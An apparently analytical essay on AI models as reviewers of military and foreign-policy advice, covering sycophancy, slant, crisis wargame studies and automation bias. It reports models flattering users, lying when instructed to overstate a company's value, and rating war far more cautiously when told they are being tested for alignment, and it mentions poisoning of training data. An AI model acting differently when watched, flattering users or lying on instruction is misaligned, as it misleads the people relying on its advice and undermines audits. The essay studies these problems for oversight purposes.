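| 0 | 40 | 60 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 65 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 72 | 76 | 25 |

Egorov and Sonin also conclude that sophisticated users filter out the predictable political part of the advice but still learn less than they would from an honest adviser. Conlon and Schwardmann offer a more optimistic model, in which users who expect sycophancy decode the message. In the example, this corresponds to reports with no random error.

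People who underestimate the slant do worse, because they treat the AI's shift toward their own hopes as evidence. If the evidence supports 50 per cent, a president who hopes for 80 would be told 65, and an opposition leader who hopes for 20 would be told 35. They would then disagree by 30 points on a question of fact, although the same AI had read the same file for both of them.

Another result is that better-informed people receive more informative and less tilted advice, so a reviewer should be more useful to a leader who has studied the options paper first. A further result is that the distortion matters most when a person's wishes and beliefs differ, contrary to the usual picture of an echo chamber. A reviewer can talk a president who wants a blockade out of doubting that it will work, but it has little to add for one who is already convinced. The doubtful president is also more likely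 to ask for a review.

### Leaning towards the model's own view

A model can also push users towards its own opinions, and *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that language models do this covertly. The usual tests miss this because sycophancy tests measure how far a model defers to the user's stated position, while tests of political balance mostly ask it to argue for each side or answer slanted versions of the same question. In the terms used for officers, sycophancy resembles trimming, and pushing users towards the model's own opinions resembles steering. A developer could reduce sycophancy without stopping the model from steering.

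*Advising or Convincing?* cites studies in which a model's advice swayed people who knew it came from a bot, but also one in which the effect of ordinary conversation was too small to detect. According to the paper, telling people that a system is sycophantic changes their opinion of it but doesn't reliably reduce its influence on them. A warning label on an AI review might therefore achieve very little.

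CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* tested eight language models on 400 foreign policy scenarios written by experts. Some models were more likely to recommend escalation than others, probably because of differences in training data and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). But all eight recommended more escalatory responses for the United States, Britain and France than for China and Russia. A reviewer with this slant might treat an American blockade as a normal response and expect China or Russia to react more mildly than they actually would. The models date from 2024 and their makers have since replaced them, so the pattern may have changed.

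A model can become biased without anyone intending it. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* notes that news organisations increasingly block the programs that collect text for AI, while some campaign websites stay open. Models then take in campaign material as if it were neutral data. Some models also often repeat political claims without evaluating them, to avoid accusations of bias. A reviewer that worked only from a classified file would avoid part of this problem. One that searched the web for evidence of an adversary's intentions might find many official statements but little of the reporting that tests them.

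User feedback could add to the slant. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) simulates nearly identical models and a population divided between left and right. Users choose among the models, each model adjusts to feedback from its own users, and the models can drift apart politically. If a government kept the model its officials liked best and let their feedback shape it, the reviewer might gradually come to reflect the governing party's outlook. The simulation shows only that such drift is possible.

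Some people may also try to slant a model on purpose. The Harvard Gazette (2026) quotes a speaker at a February panel who said that Russian attacks were already manipulating AI training data. Another speaker, the former White House adviser Carmem Domingues, warned that AI companies might accept advertising money from foreign adversaries and that users would never see the effects. In March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said he worried that a rogue developer could "poison" a model the armed forces had come to depend on. Michael was defending the Pentagon's side in its dispute with Anthropic, but the risk applies to any supplier, including one whose owner has access to the president.

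The security expert Bruce Schneier told the Harvard panel that overconfident and obsequious answers result from corporate decisions and are not inherent in the technology. If so, a customer as large as the Pentagon could insist on better answers. Schneier also expects governments to have their own AI for some purposes. That would reduce the companies' influence over the reviewer but increase the government's.

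### Leaning towards the office in charge

Small changes in a request can reverse a model's reading of the evidence. For AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, researchers asked a model to draft replies to two German politicians' offices about AI regulation, each containing an "evidence-based assessment". The model wrote to the office of the centre-left politician Saskia Esken that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and to the office of the centre-right politician Friedrich Merz that it favoured caution about sweeping rules. It expressed medium confidence in both replies.

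The two offices' emails also expressed opposite worries, so the names alone may not have caused the reversal. Similar changes had no effect in some of the other tests. The most instructive detail may be the prompt's instruction to be "maximally helpful to this recipient", which an official could easily write without meaning to slant anything.

AlgorithmWatch also had the model rate an argument for nuclear power, changing only its source. The argument scored 0.78 out of 1 when attributed to a university's economic institute and 0.58 when attributed to an anti-nuclear foundation. The model treated the foundation as an implausible source for such an argument. People usually give an argument more weight when it goes against its source's known position, which is why a general's warning against a larger force tends to impress them. An AI reviewer that rated arguments as this model did would mark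 such a warning down. One precaution would be to have the model assess the arguments with the names removed, and restore the names in the final report.

An office could also slant the instructions deliberately. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger ran a quick test in which he instructed each model to overstate a company's value tenfold. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4o lied, GPT-5 told the truth, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 dodged the question. Roger tried each model only once, and newer models have replaced them, but the mixed results suggest that a buyer should not assume a model will refuse such instructions.

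CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* argues that careful instruction and fine-tuning could reduce the biases found in its foreign policy tests. This is probably true, but an office could use the same tools to add a bias. It could also leave the instructions alone and withhold a document, such as the logisticians' objection to a blockade, and even a neutral model could not report an objection it had not been shown.

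### Can testing expose the slant?

The best reply to all of these worries is that anyone with access to a model can test it repeatedly. An auditor can easily ask a model the same question 200 times, with no memory of earlier runs, and change only what the president is known to want, which is impossible with a general. If an auditor ran the blockade memo 200 times with each of two descriptions of the president, a difference of about 10 percentage points in how often the model endorsed the memo would be distinguishable from chance. With 2,000 runs for each description, a difference of about 3 points would be enough.

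Egorov and Sonin propose a sharper test, in which an auditor varies a user's stated preferences and prior beliefs independently. They show that this can reveal how strongly an AI responds to the facts, even if the auditor cannot change the facts. The test suits military advice because an auditor cannot rerun a blockade under different conditions and may never learn its true chance of success.

An auditor could keep the blockade file fixed and change two figures in the request: the chance of success the president hopes for and the chance the president believes is right. Suppose the average reports were as follows (these figures are also invented).

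| | President believes 20% | President believes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| President hopes for 20% | 35 | 47 |
| President hopes for 80% | 53 | 65 |

Raising the hope by 60 points moves the report by 18, so the hope has a weight of 18/60, or 0.3. Raising the belief by 60 points moves the report by 12, so the belief has a weight of 0.2. If the report is a weighted average of hope, belief and evidence, the evidence must have the remaining 0.5. The auditor doesn't need to know the true chance of success to calculate these weights.

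Varying the two figures separately matters because a belief can contain information. A president who thinks the blockade will fail may have heard something from an ally, and a sensible reviewer might take that into account. But hoping for success does not make a blockade more likely to work, so the reviewer should give the president's hope no weight.

Such a test cannot detect a slant that stays the same whoever is asking, so a model that overestimated every blockade's chance of success by 15 points would pass. An auditor could compare it with models from other developers, but they may all have the same slant, as CSIS's eight models did in how they treated different countries. The model may also have information about a real president's views from the news, whatever the request says about them. The results no longer apply once the developer updates the model or the office rewrites its instructions.

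Running an AI reviewer repeatedly can help an honest auditor, but it can also help a dishonest office get a weak memo approved. If the reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of passing a weak memo, an office that runs it five times and forwards only the best result has an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.7⁵). These repeated runs would attract less notice than a general who gave five different answers.

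Leaders can also consult a model that nobody has audited, as Trump did with Grok. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often spends one or two hours a day using chatbots, especially Claude, to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister.

Finally, a leader may not believe an impartial finding. After listening to books about the Trump and Biden presidencies, Roger argued that presidents have understandable reasons to discount unwelcome advice. Some of the people around them do want to sabotage them, so they learn to watch for disloyalty, and the run of victories that brought them to office rewarded confidence in their own judgement. When the facts are unclear, they struggle to know how seriously to take a dissenting view. This made Roger more pessimistic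 about how useful even very advanced AI advisers would be. A published audit might help a little if it showed that the reviewer gave the same answer whatever the president was said to want. A suspicious president would then have one less reason to dismiss the finding, but could still question who had chosen the documents.

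## How do AI models judge simulated crises?

An AI reviewer with no slant could still have poor judgement. Researchers have mostly tested how language models judge war by having them play crisis games, in which a model acts as a leader or adviser and chooses what to do. The models looked reckless in some games and timid in others. Nearly all the games test how well a model chooses an action, but a reviewer has to find faults in someone else's choice.

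### The first games

The best-known early experiment, reported in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), simulated eight imaginary countries over 14 days. In each run, a single model controlled all eight countries. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. They tested five models from three starting points (an invasion, a cyberattack and a neutral opening) and ran each combination ten times.

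All five models escalated at first, and none showed a significant move towards de-escalation later. GPT-3.5 had the largest rise, with its average escalation score going from about 10 to 26 after a neutral opening. Only 0.21 per cent of its actions were nuclear strikes, but each run contained nearly 600 actions, which means about 12 strikes in ten runs. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training used nuclear weapons in about 7 per cent of its actions, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it." No people played, so the experiment cannot show directly whether the models were more warlike than human leaders would have been.

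Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the neutral version with one small model, Mistral-7B. When they added a short instruction to think privately about de-escalation before acting, the average score fell by 57 per cent. Making the model's output less random cut the score by up to 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But an official could presumably use an equally short instruction to make the model escalate more. The game also did not measure whether countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave way on everything would have scored well.

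*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared AI models with 214 national security experts. The experts worked in 48 teams to advise the president during a naval stand-off with China near Taiwan. They first recommended rules for opening fire, including with a new AI-enabled weapon, and then a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated similar teams, in 80 games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The more advanced models were therefore less like the experts, but the researchers designed the game to have no best answer, so a difference was not necessarily a mistake.

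More worryingly, GPT-3.5 recommended firing on Chinese vessels more often when it was given the president's instructions, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told them to reach an agreement through discussion. Describing every adviser as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to what the team recommended. A staff that asked one of these models to simulate a debate would have seen very little disagreement, although Lamparth and colleagues expected better models to improve on this.

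A game at George Mason University in December 2023 gave nearly the opposite impression of GPT-4, although it was based on a scenario from the same wargaming group at Stanford. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes how GPT-4 played one committee of the National Security Council and people played another. Both faced a crisis in which Chinese forces stopped American ships from reaching a disabled destroyer. The people threatened force, launched cyber operations and escorted merchant ships through the strait. GPT-4 was more reactive and defensive, and preferred high-level talks. The team playing China backed down against the people, but against GPT-4 it attacked two island groups held by Taiwan to prepare for an invasion.

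This is weak evidence that the AI's caution invited the attack, because it was a single game and the Americans who played China were not fully separated from the human committee. GPT-4's list of recommendations is more relevant to review. It included plans for evacuation, humanitarian aid and countering Chinese propaganda that the human committee had not considered. The committee's members said afterwards that they would often have adopted such ideas if a staff member or an AI had suggested them. But GPT-4 also failed to answer some direct questions. A reviewer like this could help find omissions, but a lack of objections to part of a paper would not mean that part was sound.

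### Newer models

The most alarming results with newer models come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Payne, a professor at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent.

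GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost all four to other models, but it won six out of eight games with a deadline. Its typical peak of escalation also rose with a deadline, from nuclear posturing to beyond an explicit threat of strategic attack. The games with deadlines used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases a random accident built into the game raised GPT-5.2's choice to that level.

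The game's rules help to explain this record. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that noticed this had good reason to escalate, and would usually have lost territory by making concessions. The results show that these models will use nuclear weapons in a game that rewards escalation, but not that they would recommend using them to a president.

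In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues asked eight models for recommendations and found much less nuclear use. Experts wrote 151 scenarios. The researchers varied the country and wording, then put every prompt to each model five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios on escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

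The answers were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A president would soon lose confidence in an adviser who switched from proposing a nuclear threat to proposing talks without any new information. But consistency does not guarantee restraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

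The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines. The results do not show the split between Western and other countries found in the earlier CSIS tests.

Neither of these experiments had human players, but *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of MBA students in four simulations, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time, depending on the model. In the second round, the range fell to 16 to 33 per cent. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' roughly 17 to 33 per cent of the time, about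 as often as the models' choices did in the second round.

Students' choices are not a standard of good judgement, so low agreement with them is weak evidence of how well the models judged. The contrast between the models' actions and their explanations matters more for advice. All six models chose harsher actions in the second round, but across the simulations they explained their choices mainly in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk. A leader who read only the explanations might not notice how much harsher the recommendations had become.

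### Why the results conflict

The experiments gave the models different jobs and different choices.

| Experiment | Model's role | Available choices | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Decision-maker for each of eight countries | 27 actions | None |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Team advising the president | 21 actions over two moves | 48 expert teams |
| Jaffer and Jones | National Security Council committee | Recommendations in its own words | One human committee |
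| Payne | Leader of a nuclear power | 30 steps, from surrender to nuclear war | None |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser to a named country | Five options on escalation | None |
| Solopova and colleagues | A country or organisation | Three to six options per decision | Groups of students |

The most warlike results come from games in which models played rival leaders over many turns, so each escalation could provoke another. Models that advised one side on a single decision tended to be more restrained. The difference in role might explain this pattern, but none of these experiments tested the same model in both roles in the same crisis.

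How cautious a model seems also depends on the people it is compared with. In the George Mason game, GPT-4 seemed timid next to a committee that was ready to threaten force, but the same recommendations might have seemed bold next to a more cautious committee.

A fixed list of options can also distort the results. Jensen and colleagues repeated some of their prompts with "None of the above" as an extra choice. On arms control, where the original list offered only cooperation or refusal, models chose the new option in 14 of 24 answers, and every time they proposed cooperation on certain conditions. Real advisers often give a conditional yes, and a test that leaves out this answer will make a model seem more decisive, and sometimes more hostile, than it is.

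Small changes in wording can also affect what a model recommends. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike made one model recommend a nuclear strike 8 percentage points more often, but had no significant effect on most others. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

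In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) found that adding one sentence to a prompt markedly changed how willing models were to start a war. He told 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to act as a leader and rate their willingness to start a full-scale war from 0 to 100. The prompt gave a high or low value for each of five factors: chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times with the original prompt and ten times with "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start.

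That sentence cut the average willingness to start a war from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12 with it. This was mainly because success and domestic support counted for less, as the relative weight on civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall.

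If a defence ministry announces a safety test, the model may therefore behave more peacefully during the test than when it later reviews real papers. The same problem could affect the repeated audits for bias that Egorov and Sonin's work suggests, so auditors would need to make at least some of their tests look like ordinary staff work.

### From choosing to reviewing

No published experiment appears to have given a model a flawed recommendation on the use of force and measured how many of the flaws it found. The closest is an exercise at the US Army War College in July 2025, which Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe in *AI Command and Staff*. Army strategists on a basic course used a system running GPT-4o to help develop American policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Their proposals and the scenario material both left out Taiwan. The instructor noticed this omission, which the AI never raised.

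Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot infer the importance of something that their material doesn't mention. That goes further than their evidence, which they call anecdotal. An older model, GPT-4, had raised several options that the people in the George Mason game had missed. Wilcox and Metcalf also don't report what the students asked the AI, so it is unclear whether anyone told it to look for omissions. A direct question, such as which countries' interests the paper had ignored, might have been enough. The exercise shows that a staff should not expect a model to point out everything that is missing without being asked.

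In a second exercise that month, the same system drafted a plan that looked sound but ignored limits on resources, a mistake that a reviewer should catch. The team discovered the flaw half an hour into the game, but one member still defended the plan because "The machine said it was okay."

A model that plays a crisis badly could still be a useful reviewer, because a reviewer would only have to report dangers, and somebody else would decide what to do about them. In Payne's games, models often identified a danger and then ignored it. Gemini wrote that its opponent's habit of "crying wolf" might conceal preparations for a real strike. It still predicted that the opponent would show restraint, and the game ended that turn in all-out nuclear war. Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, but escalated sharply on the same turn.

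The preferences that models show in these games could still affect which faults they report. A cautious model might list every risk of bombing and overlook the risks of waiting. In the George Mason game, it might have objected to escorting merchant ships, one of the steps the human players took before China backed down. Testers could check for this by giving a model two papers with equally serious flaws, one recommending a strike and the other a delay, and comparing how many flaws it finds in each.

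### Asking Claude about Iran after the event

Some people have tested AI advice against a real war. Alex de Waal, who leads the World Peace Foundation's research on Africa and famine, asked Claude to write a memo from the national security adviser to the president. He describes the test in the foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* He asked about the risks of joining Israel in an attack on Iran that began with killing the Supreme Leader. He told Claude to use only public material dated no later than 26 February 2026, when Trump held his final meeting with his advisers.

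Claude wrote the memo in about four minutes. It gave a 10 to 15 per cent chance of a rapid political collapse in Iran, 40 to 50 per cent of a prolonged regional war, and 35 to 45 per cent of a stalemate that left hardliners stronger. It predicted that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz without waiting for the military situation to become clear, and that American and Israeli aims would diverge. De Waal confirmed that all the sources dated from before the deadline.

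That check cannot rule out hindsight, because de Waal wrote the prompt after the attack. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that a fair forecast can use only what people knew on a given date, but a model's training data may include later events. If the data includes the outcome, the model may repeat it instead of predicting it. De Waal does not say which version of Claude he used. If he asked within a few weeks of the attack, its training had probably ended before the war, so the outcome would not have been in its training data.

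Telling a model to ignore later events does not reliably prevent hindsight. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) distinguishes between what a model mentions and what influences its forecast. A model can leave later facts out of its stated reasoning and still benefit from them in its forecast, so a reader who searched the memo for anachronisms might find none.

Hindsight can also get in through web searches. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) warns that later information can get past date filters because the dates attached to web pages are unreliable. A news article dated 20 February might include a paragraph an editor added in March.

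The prompt is another source of hindsight. De Waal already knew how the war had started when he asked Claude about that kind of attack and told it to cover Iran's retaliation. Trump could have asked the same question in February, when his advisers were discussing such an attack. But he would also have had to ask about several wars that never happened, and nobody has published Claude's memos on those.

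A little hindsight can make a forecaster look much better. Suppose a model would give an event a 50 per cent chance without hindsight, but gives it 90 per cent after training on news about it. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. If the event occurred, the model's error falls from 0.25 to 0.01, although its judgement is no better.

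Claude's memo did not necessarily rely on hindsight. General Caine had warned Trump before the war that Iran might block the strait, so people could have foreseen the danger from what they knew in February. His warning also means that Trump did not need Claude to tell him about it.

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested models more carefully on the early stages of the same conflict. The researchers gave the models only the information available at each moment and archived the answers while the fighting was still going on. The models were generally more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on politically ambiguous ones involving many parties. If this also holds when models review military advice, a model should be better at judging how long the navy can keep up its escorts than whether a bombing campaign will bring down a government.

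Hindsight is less of a problem in testing a reviewer than in testing a forecaster, because testers who plant a flaw in an options paper know what the model should find, however the war turned out. But it could still distort tests that use old papers. A model reviewing the case for invading Iraq in 2003 might rate the intelligence as weak only because it was trained on later reports that nobody found weapons of mass destruction. Papers about invented crises, or about real ones more recent than the model's training data, would be a fairer test.

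## Do people rely on AI advice too much or too little?

Even an AI reviewer with sound judgement is no help if its readers dismiss its findings, and it can do harm if they accept all of them. The senior participants in the Korean experiment who ignored an objection because it came from an AI may have made the first mistake, known as algorithm aversion. The Army War College player who defended the AI's flawed plan made the second, known as automation bias. Identifying either mistake requires knowing how often the AI is right.

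Relying too little on automated systems and relying on them too much have both led to deaths. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe the opposite mistake in 2003, when Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people in two accidents, partly because an automated aid made errors and the crews usually left the system on its automatic settings.

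### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias can lead to an error of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, or an error of omission, in which they fail to act because the system gave no alert. If an AI review of the blockade memo wrongly reports that the navy could not stop only the fuel tankers, and the president drops that option as a result, that is an error of commission. The staff make an error of omission if they assume the navy's figure of 90 days at sea is reliable because the review did not mention that it depends on an ally's port.

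Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, look for the causes of over-reliance on AI in the user, the technical design and the organisation. A president might trust computers too readily. A summary that prints the AI's verdict above the evidence would also encourage deference, as would an office that expected staff to justify every disagreement with the AI.

A more accurate system can make its users less careful. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the Army War College, suggests that this happens because people whose only job is to monitor a display tend to lose concentration and may also lose the skills they would need to take over.

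This can cancel out an improvement in the software. Suppose 20 of 100 options papers are distorted and an AI reviewer catches 16 of them. An aide who still reads every paper closely catches two of the other four, so two distorted papers reach the president. Now suppose a better model catches 17, and the aide, who has hardly ever seen it miss anything, stops reading closely. Three distorted papers get through. The new model would have to catch at least 19 to leave the president better off. (These figures are invented.)

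### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

The best experiment on automation bias among future American officers is one that Kahn and colleagues ran in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets. Each cadet judged whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails, with seven or ten seconds for each. The last five aircraft were harder to identify because less of each was visible. After giving a first answer, cadets usually received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right. They also varied whether they described its source as extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

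The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

The cadets were less likely than the public to follow the AI when it was wrong. In the easier rounds, where people could see the right answer for themselves, the public followed wrong advice from the AI about 18.2 per cent of the time and the cadets 8.3 per cent. These estimates adjust for age, sex, skill in the practice rounds, knowledge of AI, and attitudes to it.

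Kahn and colleagues also sort the easier rounds with AI advice into four outcomes.

| Outcome | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias: followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Correct rejection: did not follow wrong advice | about 650 (41%) | about 240 (46%) |
| Correct use: followed right advice | about 80 (5%) | about 30 (6%) |
| Algorithm aversion: did not follow right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
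| All easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |

The two correct outcomes total 731 for the public and 267 for the cadets. The table's split of each total between the two outcomes is an estimate that assumes the AI's advice was right half the time, as random assignment should have ensured.

The figures for algorithm aversion probably overstate how often cadets rejected correct advice. Taken literally, they mean that cadets rejected 229 of about 258 correct recommendations, or 89 per cent. But "following" advice here means changing an answer to match it, and the totals are so large that they seem to include every easier round with AI advice. If so, a cadet who was right from the start, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would count as averse. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. If they did equally well here, they already had the right answer in about 200 of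 the 229 cases and turned down correct advice in only about 30. The near-identical percentages for cadets and civilians therefore don't establish the paper's conclusion that the two groups were equally averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

The paper also gives two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers. In its tables, the public changed their answers in 23 per cent of their 6,254 rounds with advice, and the cadets in 14 per cent of their 2,072. Its text gives 11.6 and 6.5 per cent, without a denominator. In both sets, the cadets changed their answers roughly 60 per cent as often as the public.

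According to the second set of figures, cadets changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to how often the public changed their answers. Paying attention to testing is a good habit, but it could not help the cadets here because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random. Neither group responded very differently to the AI than to the human analyst.

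Kahn and colleagues think the cadets may have done better because West Point teaches them about AI, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the practice task than the public, who got 52 per cent right, and more of them were studying science or engineering. The surveys were also three years apart. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap does not matter because identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, but ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and by 2025 many people had learned from experience that a fluent machine can be wrong. Even if the cadets' training is the explanation, it was "probably not representative of the average military right now", Horowitz says in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026).

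The 2022 data come from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. The study found that reliance on AI rose with knowledge of AI and then levelled off. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and those with the most came closer to relying on AI appropriately. A leader who has chatted with an AI for a few months might well be in the middle group.

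### What senior officers say they trust

Students at the American war colleges are much closer than cadets to advising a president, since the armed forces draw their generals and admirals from such officers. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The sample was small, so each officer judged nine scenarios to increase statistical power. The scenarios randomly varied nine features, such as how precise the AI was, what it did and how many civilians died. The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

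| Change in the scenario | Effect on trust (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths instead of fewest | −0.31 |
| Highest precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with people | −0.09 |
| Gathering intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

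The effect of civilian deaths is equivalent to about 1.2 points on the original five-point scale. Whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space made little difference, nor did which other countries had adopted it. The officers trusted AI more when people shared control with the machine than when people controlled it entirely by hand, so they were not simply hostile to automation. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but accepted that it would be a large part of the future.

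The article presents these results as evidence about AI in "strategic-level decision-making", but the officers were responding to scenarios in which the Army used a new AI technology in a large war with an equally powerful enemy. An officer who distrusts a system because it kills civilians might still trust software that finds a missing caveat in a memo. Lushenko argues that attitudes probably carry over from the battlefield to strategy, and invites sceptics to repeat the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war, which would be worth doing. For AI review, the existing results mainly suggest that senior officers would want evidence of accuracy and a person in charge.

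How much officers say they trust AI may also be a poor guide to what they would do. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers may support using systems they do not trust.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, came closer to measuring behaviour with an experiment on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, which used a replica of a real system that recommends targets. It found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Adding explanations to the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and led people to consider the recommendations more thoughtfully. Bruce Schneier publicised the study in August in *AI for Military Support* (2026), which quotes its abstract in full.

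*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what is almost certainly the same research, which Shereshevsky carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, but the difference disappeared when they received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. He objects to legal scholars who treat it as established that soldiers will rubber-stamp whatever a machine recommends.

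The study is a good reason to doubt that assumption, but it shows only that people trusted the AI less than they trusted intelligence officers. If the officers' information was more accurate, people were right to trust the AI less.

People may also behave differently in a real war, when they have many more targets to check and no researcher is watching. A reader of Schneier's post pointed out that the paper mentions reports of Israeli operators in Gaza approving an AI system's targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think that the first reports of these approvals were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, an individual's bias matters less than the organisation's rules.

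A third possibility is that people ignore the AI's information without consciously rejecting it. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* reports on simulations of decisions to use lethal force, which suggest that people may give an AI's information no weight. Most researchers assume that people give it at least some. An AI review of military advice would also have no effect if the president stopped reading the briefing before reaching it.

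Detailed explanations can make people more willing to accept a recommendation whether or not it is right. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or overly demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. For a review, the exact passage from an earlier draft would be a better explanation than a fluent paragraph about the AI's reasoning, because a reader can check the passage.

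### Does experience teach people how far to trust an AI?

People might start with too much or too little trust in an AI and correct it as they see how the AI performs. Early research suggested that they would overcorrect. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lost confidence in a statistical algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Some kept choosing the human even after seeing the algorithm do better. This would be a problem for an AI reviewer whose flags were right only 57 per cent of the time, as in the earlier illustration, because a leader might ignore later warnings after a single false alarm.

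Research on chatbots suggests the opposite. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) had people answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for. The AI built up a good or bad record in the first four discussions, and the fifth tested whether people still believed it.

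When people learned the correct answer after each discussion, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for one that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, people could not tell the two apart. The AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, and the one that had always been right 38 per cent. Trust usually started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

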